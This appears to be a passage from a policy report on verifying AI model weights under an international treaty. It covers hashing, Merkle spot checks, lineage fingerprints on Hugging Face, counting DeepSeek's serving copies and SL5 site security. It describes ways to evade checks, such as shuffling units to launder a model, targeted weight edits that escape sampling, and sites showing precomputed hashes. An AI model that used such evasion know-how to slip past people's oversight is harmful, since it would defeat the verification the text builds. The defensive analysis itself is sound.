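
Different programs may use different labels for the same tensor, or store two tensors as one, so the treaty would need a conversion table for every format it covered. It would also help to hash each tensor separately before combining the results, because the converted Kimi K3 would then match Moonshot's version on the expert layers even if the conversion had changed other tensors.

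Even with a canonical form, compressing a model or training it further changes its numbers and therefore its hashes. A canonical form would not stop deliberate disguise either. A neural network contains many small computing units, and their order makes no difference as long as each unit keeps its connections. Someone can shuffle the units and get a model that behaves the same but has different hashes. Thakur and Khoury (2026) call this kind of disguise "laundering" in *Training Leaves Traces*, and their test for shared ancestry withstood it.

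| Change to the model | What happens to the numbers | File hashes | Canonical hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming a file | Nothing | Same, but the manifest differs | Same |
| Splitting the weights into different files | Nothing | Different | Same |
| Converting the format without rounding | The layout changes | Different | Same, if the rules cover both formats |
| Shuffling the internal units | The order changes | Different | Different |
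| Compressing the weights | Most values change | Different | Different |
| Training the model further | Some or all values change | Different | Different |

Negotiators could add a rule for the order of the internal units, but it would achieve little, since a cheat could still change the hash by slightly altering one weight. A canonical form helps prevent false alarms between states that are trying to comply. Catching cheats requires a lineage fingerprint, a measurement that stays similar in a model's descendants.

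Both governments would also have to trust the extra software. Anyone can calculate a plain SHA-256 hash with a standard tool and check it with another. A program that rearranges a terabyte of weights before hashing them has more room for mistakes or hidden tricks. *H-CRSPV* still lists its own encoder among the parts that users have to trust, even though an independently written program tests it. A registry should probably list both the plain file hashes and the canonical hash, so that inspectors could try the plain hashes first and use the canonical one if those didn't match.

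### Checking one piece with a Merkle tree

An inspector has to process an entire file to check it against an ordinary hash. A *Merkle tree* lets the inspector check one piece at a time against a single declared value.

Suppose the software cuts one terabyte of weights into 250,000 blocks of 4 megabytes each. It hashes each block, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 125,000 values. It pairs and hashes those to get 62,500, and repeats this until only one value remains, called the *root*. If a round starts with an odd number of values, the software adds a filler to complete the last pair. Reducing 250,000 values to one takes 18 rounds, because 250,000 is between 2¹⁷ (131,072) and 2¹⁸ (262,144).

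The state puts only the 32-byte root in its declaration. Later, an inspector asks for block 100,000. The site provides the block, along with the 18 hashes that the inspector needs to work up to the root, one for each round:

- The inspector hashes the 4-megabyte block.
- The inspector joins the result with the hash of the neighboring block and hashes the pair.
- The inspector joins that result with the next hash the site provided, and continues through all 18.

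If the final value equals the declared root, the block and its position match what the state committed to. A site that changed even one bit of the block would have to find other hashes that led to the same root, which SHA-256 makes infeasible. The 18 hashes take 18 × 32 = 576 bytes.

The tree also reduces the computation needed for updates. Gan and Ghodsi point out that when one block changes, the software only has to recalculate the values between that block and the root.

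For most purposes, an ordinary manifest works as well as the tree, since a plain list of all 250,000 block hashes takes up only 8 megabytes. The tree is more useful when the state does not want to hand over the list. If a developer trains a second model by changing a few layers of an existing one, the untouched layers keep their old hashes, so a rival with both lists could see that the models are related and which parts changed. Declaring only the root of each tree reveals neither. If a state wants to conceal even the root until a later date, it can declare a hidden commitment instead.

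### Spot checks

With a Merkle tree, an inspector can test a random sample of blocks instead of reading the whole terabyte. If a fraction *f* of the blocks no longer match and the inspector checks *k* blocks at random, the chance of finding at least one bad block is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

Each check has a 1 − *f* chance of landing on a good block, so the chance that all *k* of them do is (1 − *f*)ᵏ. If 1% of the blocks are bad, the chance that 300 checks all miss them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the inspector finds the problem about 95% of the time after reading just 1.2 gigabytes. At the hashing speed above, that takes around five seconds instead of more than an hour.

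| Share of blocks altered | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Checks needed for 95% | Data to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 | 0.1 GB |
| 1% | 95% | 299 | 1.2 GB |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 | 12 GB |

Cloud customers have a similar problem when they store files with a company they don't trust. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues devised a way for a customer to check that the server still has the data without downloading all of it. The server has to answer questions about randomly chosen blocks, while the customer keeps only a small, fixed amount of information.

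The inspector has to choose the blocks, and only after the state has declared the root. A site that knew the choice in advance could keep those blocks intact and replace the rest.

How well random checks detect changes to weights depends on the kind of edit. Ordinary further training of the whole model changes numbers almost everywhere, so a handful of checks would expose it. A targeted edit is much harder to find. If someone alters a single 40-megabyte tensor, only about 10 of the 250,000 blocks change, and 300 random checks would find one of them about 1% of the time. The edit could still matter, for example by making the model comply with requests it used to refuse.

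An inspector should therefore hash the whole model when the exact version matters, such as when a safety test has to apply to the model in service. This is well worth the hour it takes. Spot checks are better for quickly confirming that ten declared storage sites all still hold roughly what they should.

### What a match proves

If an inspector calculates a file's hash and it matches the declaration, the file is, for all practical purposes, identical to the one the state declared. The inspector has to see the calculation, because a site that has deleted the weights or moved them elsewhere can still provide the 64-character hash it recorded earlier. Inspectors also cannot rely on the site's own computer, which someone may have programmed to display the expected hash. If they use their own computer, the weights have to pass through it, and the state will worry that they might keep a copy. The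 two sides would need a machine that both trust, or an arrangement in which the inspector's computer never leaves the building.

A matching hash identifies only the file on the disk. To learn what the chips are running, a verifier needs attestation, which is a signed report from a chip on what it has loaded.

A matching hash does not show that a model is safe, because dangerous models can be hashed too. CoSAI makes the same point about signatures, which do not guarantee that a model performs well or produces fair results. Developers can attach test results to the signed record, and the signature then shows who vouched for the results, but not whether they are true.

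A match also does not establish where the model came from. Suppose that one country steals a model from another and both declare it. The registry would contain the same hash twice, which would be strong evidence of copying but would not show who trained the model. The declaration dates would support the victim's claim only if the victim declared the model first. A signature would not settle the dispute, because the thief could sign the file as easily as the owner.

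Finally, a hash doesn't show how many copies of a file exist, because identical copies have the same hash. Curtmola, Khan and colleagues studied a related problem in cloud storage. A customer pays for several copies of a file as insurance against loss, but the storage company may secretly keep only one and use it to answer every check. Their solution makes each copy unique, so the company has to produce all of them when challenged. This proves that a minimum number of copies exist, but a treaty needs proof of a maximum, which checks on the declared copies cannot provide.

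### Recognizing a leaked model

Hashes can help identify weights that appear where they shouldn't. If a developer has published a model's hash, anyone who finds a suspicious file can hash it and compare the two, without needing the original weights or the developer's help. A site that hosts models could run this comparison on every upload and block a match before anyone downloaded it. Publishing the hash reveals little beyond the model's existence, since nobody can reconstruct a terabyte of weights from 32 bytes. A state that wanted to keep the model's existence secret could give its hashes to the verifier in confidence and let the verifier do the comparing.

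Comparing hashes finds only exact copies. If the person who leaks the model changes one bit, the new hash looks unrelated to the published one. The hash can also change without anyone intending it, because people who share models routinely convert and compress them. A mismatch is therefore almost no help in determining whether the file came from the secret model, although a match is close to conclusive.

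Hashes of smaller pieces make the comparison harder to evade. If the leaker changes one number and leaves the layout alone, 249,999 of the 250,000 block hashes still match. But adding one byte near the start of the file shifts everything after it relative to the block boundaries, so nearly all of the hashes change. Hashing each tensor separately avoids this, because a tensor's contents are the same wherever it sits in the file.

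Compression also stops the tensor hashes from matching, since it changes numbers throughout the model. A thief who isn't trying to hide where a stolen model came from might still compress it to run it on fewer chips.

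## Tracking derivatives: the Hugging Face model hub

A hash can no longer identify a model once someone compresses it or trains it further, and people do both to public models every day. Hugging Face, whose Hub is the largest public collection of models, therefore asks uploaders to name the model they started from, which creates a voluntary registry of derivatives. The gaps in this registry show how many derivatives go unrecorded even when most uploaders presumably have nothing to hide.

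### What the Hub records

Each model on the Hub has a *repository*, a folder of files whose history Hugging Face keeps with Git, software for tracking versions of code. Every change gets an identifier and a date, so visitors can usually see what changed and download the earlier version. For large files such as weights, the Hub also shows a SHA-256 hash. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used other details the Hub supplies for each model, including its author, license, architecture and base model.

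Uploaders name a model's parent in the "base model" field. They can describe the new model as a fine-tune, a quantization (a version compressed by rounding the weights), a merge of several models or an adapter. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that works only alongside the original model. Treaty negotiators would have to decide whether a state must declare adapters, which contain none of the covered model's weights but can change its behavior.

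The field is optional, and Hugging Face does not verify it, as *modelDNA* points out. The field also holds the parent's name rather than its hash, so if a developer later replaces the weights under the same name, it does not show which version the derivative came from.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reports that Hugging Face began tracking creation dates on March 2, 2022, and that every older model carries that date. A treaty registry would face the same problem with models that existed before the first declaration, so it should record the date of declaration separately from the date of training.

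### How many derivatives there are

The Hub had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA*, up from 1.86 million when Laufer and colleagues studied it the year before. It grew by somewhat under 100,000 repositories a month.

Hugging Face's August 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes, counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Google's models come next with 82,506. Users added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. A registry of Qwen derivatives updated every 90 days, as MIRI proposes for chips, would be missing 16,000 to 19,000 new ones by the time of each update.

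Alibaba counts more than 300,000 derivatives, according to Fortune (2026), or about twice Hugging Face's figure. Alibaba may be including models hosted elsewhere. The gap may also come from Unsloth, an account that republishes other developers' models in compressed or ready-to-train form and is the Hub's third-largest source of derivatives. Someone who starts from Unsloth's version of Qwen may name Unsloth's model as the parent, so Hugging Face may not count the result toward Qwen. Two states reporting honestly could disagree in the same way unless a treaty specified whether a derivative of a derivative counts toward the original.

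Downloads are even less useful for counting copies. Fortune reports that Alibaba's models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, but one company may download the same model every time it starts a server, while another downloads it once and copies it to a hundred machines. Cumulative downloads are still a reasonable sign of how widely people have adopted a model, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses them as its main one.

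Developers also build on models from other countries. Hugging Face (2026) reports that most of the trending models on the Hub that were created in 2025 were either Chinese or derived from Chinese models. If a treaty covered similar models, an American company that fine-tuned a Chinese one would have to name a parent listed in China's declaration, so the American and Chinese declarations would need to use the same identifiers.

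### The family of one IBM model

Laufer and colleagues found 146 declared descendants of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Eighteen of them (13 quantizations and 5 fine-tunes) are declared as direct derivatives of IBM's model. The other 128 all descend from two of those fine-tunes, one of which has far more descendants than the other. The family spans five generations.

If the uploader of the fine-tune with more descendants had left the base model field blank, much of the family would have appeared unrelated to IBM. A verifier short of time should therefore check the parentage of models that already have many descendants, because one wrong entry also misplaces every model descended from it.

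### Missing and disputed parents

Most models on the Hub have no declared parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that more than 60% lacked information about their origins. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) put the share with a declared parent below 30%. If that still holds, about two million models have no declared parent.

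Some of those models have no parent to name because their developers trained them from scratch. A blank field on the Hub does not distinguish them from models that have a parent but whose uploaders didn't bother to name one. A treaty form should require the word "none" for models without a parent, so that anyone concealing a parent would have to make a statement that inspectors could prove false.

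Researchers can recover some of the missing links from other information. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) combined several fields because no single one was complete. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) searched the text of model cards, the descriptions uploaders write, for the names of other models. The correct parent was among them in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases.

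Estimates of how many models have a model card vary widely. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models, whereas Horwitz and colleagues reported in a 2025 paper that more than half have none. A parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

Conditions of use can also be lost when a model is modified. Laufer and colleagues compared the licenses of 320,065 parent-child pairs and found that the child's license differed from the parent's in 15% of them. Often the child's license was more permissive, even where the parent's terms appeared to forbid this. If a treaty attached restrictions to a covered model, they might not carry over to the model's descendants without a rule that every new entry repeat them.

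Merged models are harder to track because they have several parents. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) kept only the most downloaded parent of each merge so that no model would be counted twice in its statistics. A treaty registry should record every parent, since the one covered by the treaty might have few downloads.

Nobody appears to have measured how often a model's declared parent is wrong, but disputes do occur. *modelDNA* describes one from July 2025, when an anonymous group compared a model from the Chinese company Huawei with one of Alibaba's. A statistical pattern in the two models' weights had a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's, the group's analysis went offline, and no neutral party could repeat it. A treaty's verifier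 could be that neutral party if both sides agreed on the test beforehand.

### When the parent disappears

In August 2024, Runway removed its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the most popular image generators. Other users uploaded the model again under a different account. The removal did not affect copies on people's own computers or fine-tuned versions that contained a full set of weights. People with adapters needed another copy of the original model to use them.

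The deletion damaged the records more than the model. A derivative's entry still names the deleted page unless its uploader edits it, but visitors can no longer inspect the parent model there. If someone else later took over the deleted name, the old derivatives would appear to descend from the new model.

A treaty registry could avoid this by identifying parent models by hash and never erasing an entry. When a state retired a model, the registry would keep its hash and a lineage fingerprint. The fingerprint is made from the weights, so it has to be made before the last copy is gone.

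### Reading descent from the weights

Horwitz and colleagues (2024) tried to rebuild models' family trees without help from uploaders. For each pair of models, their method measures the distance between the weights in corresponding layers and averages the results. In a test family of 21 models, the average distance between two models had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between them in the tree.

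Distance alone doesn't show which model came first, so the method also uses the change in the number of extreme weights, which tends to grow while a model learns general skills and shrink when it specializes. An algorithm then finds the tree that best fits both measurements. The method needs every model's weights but doesn't have to run the models, and it finishes a test set in minutes on an ordinary processor.

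The main tests used sets of 105 image models from five families, with 100 parent-child links in each set. A link counted as correct only if the method identified both the pair and which model was the parent. The method found 94% of links when all the models were full fine-tunes and 83% when some used adapters. On five real versions of Stable Diffusion, it made one mistake, listing version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3 instead of a sibling.

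These results are good enough to suggest where to look but not to accuse anyone. The researchers also helped the method by supplying the number of families and the kind of training each model had received. Checking every pair of models on the Hub would take about 4.2 trillion comparisons, although pairs whose models have different shapes could be skipped.

Thakur and Khoury's centered residual signatures answer a narrower question, whether two models of the same shape share an ancestor. Language models process text through a series of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the block's input. The method multiplies a block's output weights by its input weights to get a square grid of numbers, *M*. Training gives this grid a strong diagonal in unrelated models too, so the method removes it:

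*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*) / *d*) × *I*

Here tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal, *d* is the number of rows and *I* is a grid with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The remainder, *R*, is specific to a model and its related models. The score is the average similarity of the two models' *R* grids across all blocks. It is 1 for identical models and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The method requires both sets of weights but no test data. On 45 pairs of small language models, the lowest score for a true descendant was 0.855 and the highest for an unrelated model was 0.004. Thakur and Khoury then compared Meta's Llama 2 with ten public models of the same shape. Two light fine-tunes scored above 0.99, and Code Llama, which Meta had trained much further, scored 0.336. None of the seven unrelated models scored above 0.0004.

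The gap is impressive, but the score is the same whichever model came first, so it could not show which of two countries had copied the other. It also cannot detect *distillation*, in which a new model is trained on another's answers without starting from its weights. Such a model is not a derivative by the definition used here, though negotiators of a treaty concerned with dangerous abilities might want to cover it anyway.

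### Relatives and strangers

Other fingerprints compare what happens inside two models as they process the same text. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu et al., 2026) found that three of these fingerprints wrongly classified 71% to 100% of unrelated pairs as related, because models trained separately on similar material develop similar internal states.

One of the three, REEF, matched all 48 derivatives to the correct family out of six in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* by Xu and Sheng (2026). But when Tang and colleagues tested whether two models were related at all, REEF classified every pair as related. Inspectors who find an unknown file need the second kind of test, because the file may belong to no declared family. A test that always picks the best match would wrongly assign such a file to one.

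Tang and colleagues' own method tracks how a model's internal state changes from layer to layer. They run 200 short texts through the model and record how much each layer changes the state, how that amount differs from the previous layer's, and how far the state has moved overall. The verifier must be able to run the suspect model and read its internal states, but needs only a stored fingerprint of the original. Kimi K2's fingerprint takes up about 0.14 megabytes, so a registry could easily keep one for every declared model.

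The test compared 14 source models with a pool of 56 models from seven families, giving 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the method made no errors. Two older methods based on weights also raised no false alarms, but they missed 8% and 6% of the related pairs.

The method still worked after ordinary fine-tuning, compression and merging. Deliberately disguised models are harder to identify, and *modelDNA* warns that researchers have already beaten fingerprints once thought robust. Tang and colleagues protect against this partly by keeping the 200 texts secret. In an inspection, the state would therefore have to run its model on texts it was not allowed to see, which again requires a machine that both sides trust.

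### False alarms in a large collection

A test with no false alarms in 672 tries can still have a false-alarm rate too high for the Hub. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so any rate up to about 3/*n* is plausible after a perfect record. The last column below applies the highest plausible rate to a search of 2.9 million models for descendants of one stolen model.

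| Test | Unrelated pairs | False alarms | Highest plausible rate | False alarms in 2.9 million models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and Khoury, small language models | 24 | 0 | 11.7% | 340,000 |
| *modelDNA* | 107 | 0 | 2.8% | 80,000 |
| Tang and colleagues | 672 | 0 | 0.44% | 12,900 |

The true rates may be far lower, but the calculation also favors the tests by treating every pair as independent. Tang and colleagues' 672 pairs come from only seven families, and Thakur and Khoury caution that the number of separately trained models matters more than the number of pairs.

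Now suppose that the Hub contains 100 real descendants of the stolen model and that the test finds all of them.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flagged models that are real descendants |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 2,900 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 290 | 26% |
| 0.001% | 29 | 78% |

Even a test that correctly clears 99.9% of unrelated models would wrongly flag 29 models for every real descendant. Showing that a test achieves the error rate in the table's bottom row would require correctly classifying about 300,000 independent pairs of unrelated models. The work also grows with the registry, because at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the Hub's new uploads alone would produce nearly 100 false alarms a month for each declared model.

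Searchers can reduce false alarms by first discarding models of the wrong shape. If that left 29,000 candidates, including all 100 descendants, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 29 false alarms. A second kind of fingerprint would remove more of these, as long as it did not wrongly flag the same models. *modelDNA* could do a first pass with fairly few resources, since it reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes per model. One computer would need 11 years to check the whole Hub, but a hundred would need 40 days.

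Fingerprints work much better for inspecting a site than for searching the internet. If inspectors found 20 undeclared files at a site and compared each with 30 declared models, they would make 600 comparisons. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per comparison, they should expect less than one false alarm. If one occurred, they could ask the site for training records to resolve it.

A treaty should treat hash matches and fingerprint matches differently. A hash identifies one file, but *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes conclusions from a fingerprint as "generally probabilistic rather than cryptographically guaranteed". An undeclared file whose hash matches a covered model would be enough to establish a breach, while a fingerprint match should only oblige the state to explain where the model came from.

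*modelDNA* treats a false accusation as worse than a missed relative, so it gives no verdict in doubtful cases. That is sensible for a public tool that names companies. A verifier looking for copies of a dangerous model might prefer a lower threshold for flagging a match, since a missed copy could do far more harm than an unnecessary question. The verifier would need a much higher threshold before accusing a government of lying.

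## Counting inference copies: DeepSeek's serving fleet

Hashes and fingerprints identify a model but do not count its copies. Even the developer may struggle to count the copies of a model in service, because it splits the weights over many chips, duplicates some parts and changes the arrangement during the day. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures on the machines running its V3 and R1 models, which make it possible to attempt a count. The figures are nearly two years old, and a treaty would have little reason to count copies of these models, since anyone can download them, but a company could serve a secret model in the same way.

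### How one model fills many chips

V3 and R1 share a design and have 671 billion parameters each, so at one byte per parameter a full set of weights takes up about 671 gigabytes. DeepSeek ran them on servers (*nodes*) with eight NVIDIA H800 chips each. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a node has 640 gigabytes, slightly too little to hold a full set of weights.

Both models are *mixtures of experts*. Of their 61 layers, 58 each contain 256 small networks, called experts, eight of which are selected to process each token. Each of these layers also has a "shared" expert that processes every token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model's internal width is 7,168 and each expert's is 2,048. Each expert consists of three grids of 7,168 × 2,048 parameters, or about 44 million parameters in total, so the selectable experts contain 256 × 58 × 44 million, or about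 654 billion. The rest of the model has about 17 billion.

The work also has two stages. *Prefill* reads the user's prompt, and *decode* produces the answer one token at a time. DeepSeek's *Day 6*, the company's account of its serving system, describes a separate kind of unit for each stage:

- A prefill unit has 4 nodes, or 32 chips. For each layer with experts, every chip holds nine selectable experts and the shared one.
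- A decode unit has 18 nodes, or 144 chips. For each of those layers, every chip holds two selectable experts and the shared one.

Both arrangements have room for 288 selectable experts per layer (32 × 9 or 144 × 2), which is 32 more than the model has. DeepSeek fills the extra places with second copies of the busiest experts, so that a few overloaded chips don't slow down the rest. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) explains that demand for each expert shifts over time and between subject areas. DeepSeek therefore chooses the duplicates again about every ten minutes, according to its technical report.

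If every chip also holds the 17 billion parameters outside the selectable experts, a prefill chip has about 40 billion parameters in memory, or 6% of the model, and a decode chip has about 22 billion, or 3%. An inspector who read one chip's memory would not find a complete copy. Collecting a full set from a decode unit would take at least 128 of its 144 chips, because each chip holds only two of the 256 experts in a layer. The whole unit is therefore the natural thing to count.

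### Between 13 and 57 copies

Over the 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025, Beijing time, DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 nodes for the two models together. The fleet would hold about 57 full sets of weights (226.75 / 4) if every unit were a four-node prefill unit, or about 13 (226.75 / 18) if every unit were an 18-node decode unit.

Neither extreme is possible, since the service needs both kinds of unit. But DeepSeek also reported reading 608 billion tokens and producing 168 billion that day, and gave average speeds per node of about 73,700 tokens a second for reading and 14,800 for writing. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the two stages needed roughly:

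- Prefill: 608 billion / (73,700 × 86,400) ≈ 95 nodes, or 24 units
- Decode: 168 billion / (14,800 × 86,400) ≈ 131 nodes, or 7 units

That makes about 31 full sets on average. The two node counts add up almost exactly to the reported 226.75, probably because DeepSeek calculated the speeds from the same records, so the match is not independent confirmation. These sets are split between two models, V3 and R1. A registry would need a separate count for each, but DeepSeek did not publish how many nodes ran each model.

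The count depends on the size of the serving units as well as on how busy the service is. The technical report from December 2024 described a decode unit of 40 nodes, more than twice the size DeepSeek reported two months later. With units that large, the same 131 decode nodes would hold about three full sets instead of seven. Huawei's cloud division has used smaller units. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a production setup of 16 servers, with four prefill units of two servers each and one decode unit of eight, which implies five full sets.

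At the other extreme, vLLM's *DeepSeek R1*, a guide to running the model with popular open-source software, by default puts all of R1 on one node of eight H200 chips, which have more memory than H800s. A fleet of 227 such nodes would hold 227 full sets of weights. Two states with the same number of nodes could therefore make very different honest declarations, one of 31 copies and the other of 227.

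### Duplicates, disks and backups

A state could instead add up all the weights in its chips' memory and divide by the size of the model, but this would be a poor measure for a treaty. A prefill unit holds 32 × 40 billion parameters, about 1.9 times the model, and a decode unit holds 144 × 22 billion, about 4.8 times. By this measure the average fleet contained about 80 copies, but nobody could assemble 80 working models from it, because at least 224 of the 256 experts in each layer appear only once per unit.

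Stored copies matter more than copies in chip memory, since every set of weights in memory was loaded from a file. DeepSeek's account gives no figures for stored weights. The "on-disk KV cache" it mentions holds the results of processing earlier prompts and contains no weights.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper by Huawei's engineers, estimates how many spare copies a service might keep, using the example of eight running instances of a 671-gigabyte model. If all eight load the weights from central storage at once, each waits about 2,560 seconds (43 minutes). Loading takes about five seconds if the weights are already in a server's ordinary memory, so operators have a good reason to keep spares there. Giving each instance its own spare adds eight full copies, for a total of 17 including the eight running copies and the original in central storage.

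If all the servers share a pool of memory, they need only one spare copy. Huawei's pool also writes its contents to solid-state drives, so the total would be 11 copies: eight running, one in the pool, one on the drives and the original. An engineer might correctly describe either arrangement as "eight instances".

The same uncertainty applies to DeepSeek's fleet. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that every node kept a complete file on its own disk so that it could restart quickly. That would add 227 copies. RAND recommends regular backups in secure locations, so suppose there were also a master file and two backups. (RAND also advises storing weights on secure servers and not on local devices, but that presumably rules out laptops, not the disks of production servers.)

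| What counts as a copy | Average number |
|---|---|
| Each unit, if all had 18 nodes | 13 |
| Each unit, with the estimated mix | 31 |
| Each unit, if all had 4 nodes | 57 |
| All weights in chip memory, divided by the model's size | 80 |
| Each unit in the estimated mix, plus a file on every node (illustration) | 258 |
| The same, plus a master and two backups (illustration) | 261 |

Inspectors would also need to know which versions of the weights to look for. *Demystifying the Design Space and Best Practices for Heterogeneous LLM Inference* (2026) reports on a service for the Chinese model GLM-5.1 that runs prefill on chips from MetaX, a Chinese manufacturer, and decode on NVIDIA chips. The two stages use different eight-bit number formats, so their weights are rounded differently and have different hashes. If the registry listed only one version, inspectors of an ordinary service like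 this one would find undeclared weights on the chips running the other stage.

### Why the number changes within a day

DeepSeek's traffic was heavy by day and light at night, so DeepSeek ran the service on all its nodes at peak times and then used some of them for research and training. Usage peaked at 278 nodes, which would hold about 38 full sets if the mix of units stayed the same. The number of sets must have fallen below the average of 31 at night.

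ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has automated these changes across tens of thousands of chips. *Taming the Chaos* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the software, which adds and removes instances as demand changes. On one chat service it cut chip use by 41.3%. The best mix varied widely between services, from five decode instances per prefill instance to nine prefill instances per decode instance.

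Some loaded copies serve no users, so a treaty that counted only copies answering users would miss them. Before ByteDance's software removes an instance, it stops sending it requests but keeps it running, so that it can restore the instance at once if the service slows down. *WarmServe* (2025) describes loading models onto idle chips before an expected rise in demand. Developers also load weights during training, when a model generates practice answers to learn from. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a newer model, describes keeping part of the weights in chip memory throughout this work but does not give the number of nodes.

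Huawei's shared pool removes outdated models only to free up space, so a model that a state had marked as retired could unintentionally remain there for some time. Restarts would also complicate a registry that logged every load, because a unit that failed and reloaded its weights five minutes later would appear as a deletion and a new copy. A treaty should treat the reloaded unit as the same copy, at least if it returns on the same machines within a set time.

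Suppose a treaty required states to declare the number of copies on January 1. Counts at noon and midnight could differ by a dozen and both be correct. Inspectors who arrived on January 20 would find another number and could conclude nothing from the difference. A state could also lower its count by unloading copies just beforehand and reloading them minutes later.

A time-stamped log would be more useful than a figure for one day. The site would record every load and unload, and inspectors arriving at short notice would count the running units and check the count against the log for that minute. The site could falsify the log, but it would have to keep the false entries consistent with its machines at all times, because it would not know when inspectors were coming.

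### Three ways to write the rule

If the rule were to count **every loaded replica**, a state would report each unit that holds a full set of weights in chip memory, whether or not it was serving users. This count is the most direct measure of how much work the model can do, but it also reveals the most about a company's business. One of DeepSeek's decode units produced about 23 billion tokens a day, worth about $50,000 at R1's price of $2.19 per million. A rival who knew the number of decode units could estimate the most the company was likely to earn from answers. DeepSeek volunteered such figures, including a theoretical income of $562,027 a day, but most companies would object to a treaty that forced them to disclose theirs. Frequent reports would also show when a company was preparing a launch.

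A total that doesn't separate prefill from decode would hide much of this. At the extremes that Li and colleagues found, a total of 31 replicas could include as few as 3 decode units or as many as 26. The rule would still miss every file on a disk, so a state with no loaded replicas could have a hundred stored copies and put one into service within minutes.

If the rule counts **every stored full set** of weights, a state would report master files, backups and complete files on servers' disks. This count reveals the size of a company's fleet if every node keeps its own file. It reveals very little about the business if the whole fleet loads from central storage, since three files can supply ten nodes or ten thousand.

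The obvious loophole is a copy that exists only in chip memory, because a site could load the weights, delete the file and keep serving users. Another is to store half of the weights at one site and half at another, so that neither has a full set. The treaty would need to count parts as a copy if the same state controls them and they could be used together to run the model.

Under a per-site ceiling, a state would promise that a site would never hold more than a certain number of copies, say 50 for DeepSeek's fleet. The number in use could then rise and fall without a new notice each time, and rivals would learn only the maximum. But a company could hide its real capacity by asking for a ceiling much higher than it needs.

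Inspectors could partly check the ceiling by counting chips. DeepSeek's 278 nodes had about 178 terabytes of chip memory, enough for at most 265 full sets of weights at one byte per parameter. Disks have no useful limit, since a single 8-terabyte portable drive could hold 11 more sets.

A ceiling would also not reveal an extra copy if the total stayed below it. If 31 copies were running under a ceiling of 50, someone could make a 32nd copy and carry it out of the building without exceeding the ceiling. The rule therefore works only if site security prevents weights from leaving.

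| Rule | What DeepSeek's fleet would report | What rivals could learn | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every loaded replica | About 31 on average, 38 at the peak | Serving capacity and its changes | Stored files |
| Every stored full set | 3 with central storage, 230 with a file on every node (illustration) | Little, unless every node has a file | Copies only in memory |
| A ceiling per site | 50, for example | Maximum capacity at most | Extra copies below the ceiling |

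The most workable arrangement is probably to list master files and backups individually and cap the number of copies in the serving fleet. Masters and backups change rarely, and each is a complete model that a thief could copy onto one drive. The fleet changes too often for a list to stay accurate. Complete files on serving nodes fit neither rule well, because they are as easy to steal as a backup but as numerous as the nodes. A treaty could ban them and require nodes to load from a shared store, though this would slow restarts.

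The ceiling should also depend on how much harm a single copy could do. A margin of 19 unexplained copies may be tolerable for a model that is dangerous only when it serves millions of people. But if one copy on a small cluster could help design a weapon, even one unexplained copy is too many, and the site would have to account for every load.

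## Keeping copies at declared sites: the SL5 security standard

A cap on the number of copies at a site and monitoring of what a model is used for both work only if the weights stay at the site. According to Scher and Thiergart, such monitoring requires that the verifier know about every running copy and that each copy have the agreed oversight.

They think the most promising route is to confine the weights to one or a few heavily secured data centers. In 2024 they estimated that this would take one to five years to develop. Developers may want such security anyway, to protect their property, but a treaty would also need security that other countries can check and that works against the government running the site.

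### From RAND's levels to a draft standard

RAND's five security levels confine weights increasingly tightly. At the second level, a company gathers all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems. At the third, employees can use the weights only through software that makes copying harder. The fourth adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and the fifth (SL5) keeps weights on a completely isolated network unless they are in production use. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, followed up by proposing a national effort to reach that level.

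The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is trying to turn that level into something companies can build. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI companies, chip suppliers, data center operators and national security officials among the participants. Lisa Thiergart, a co-author of the 2024 paper on verification, is one of the project's two leaders. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said the task force had about 40 people.

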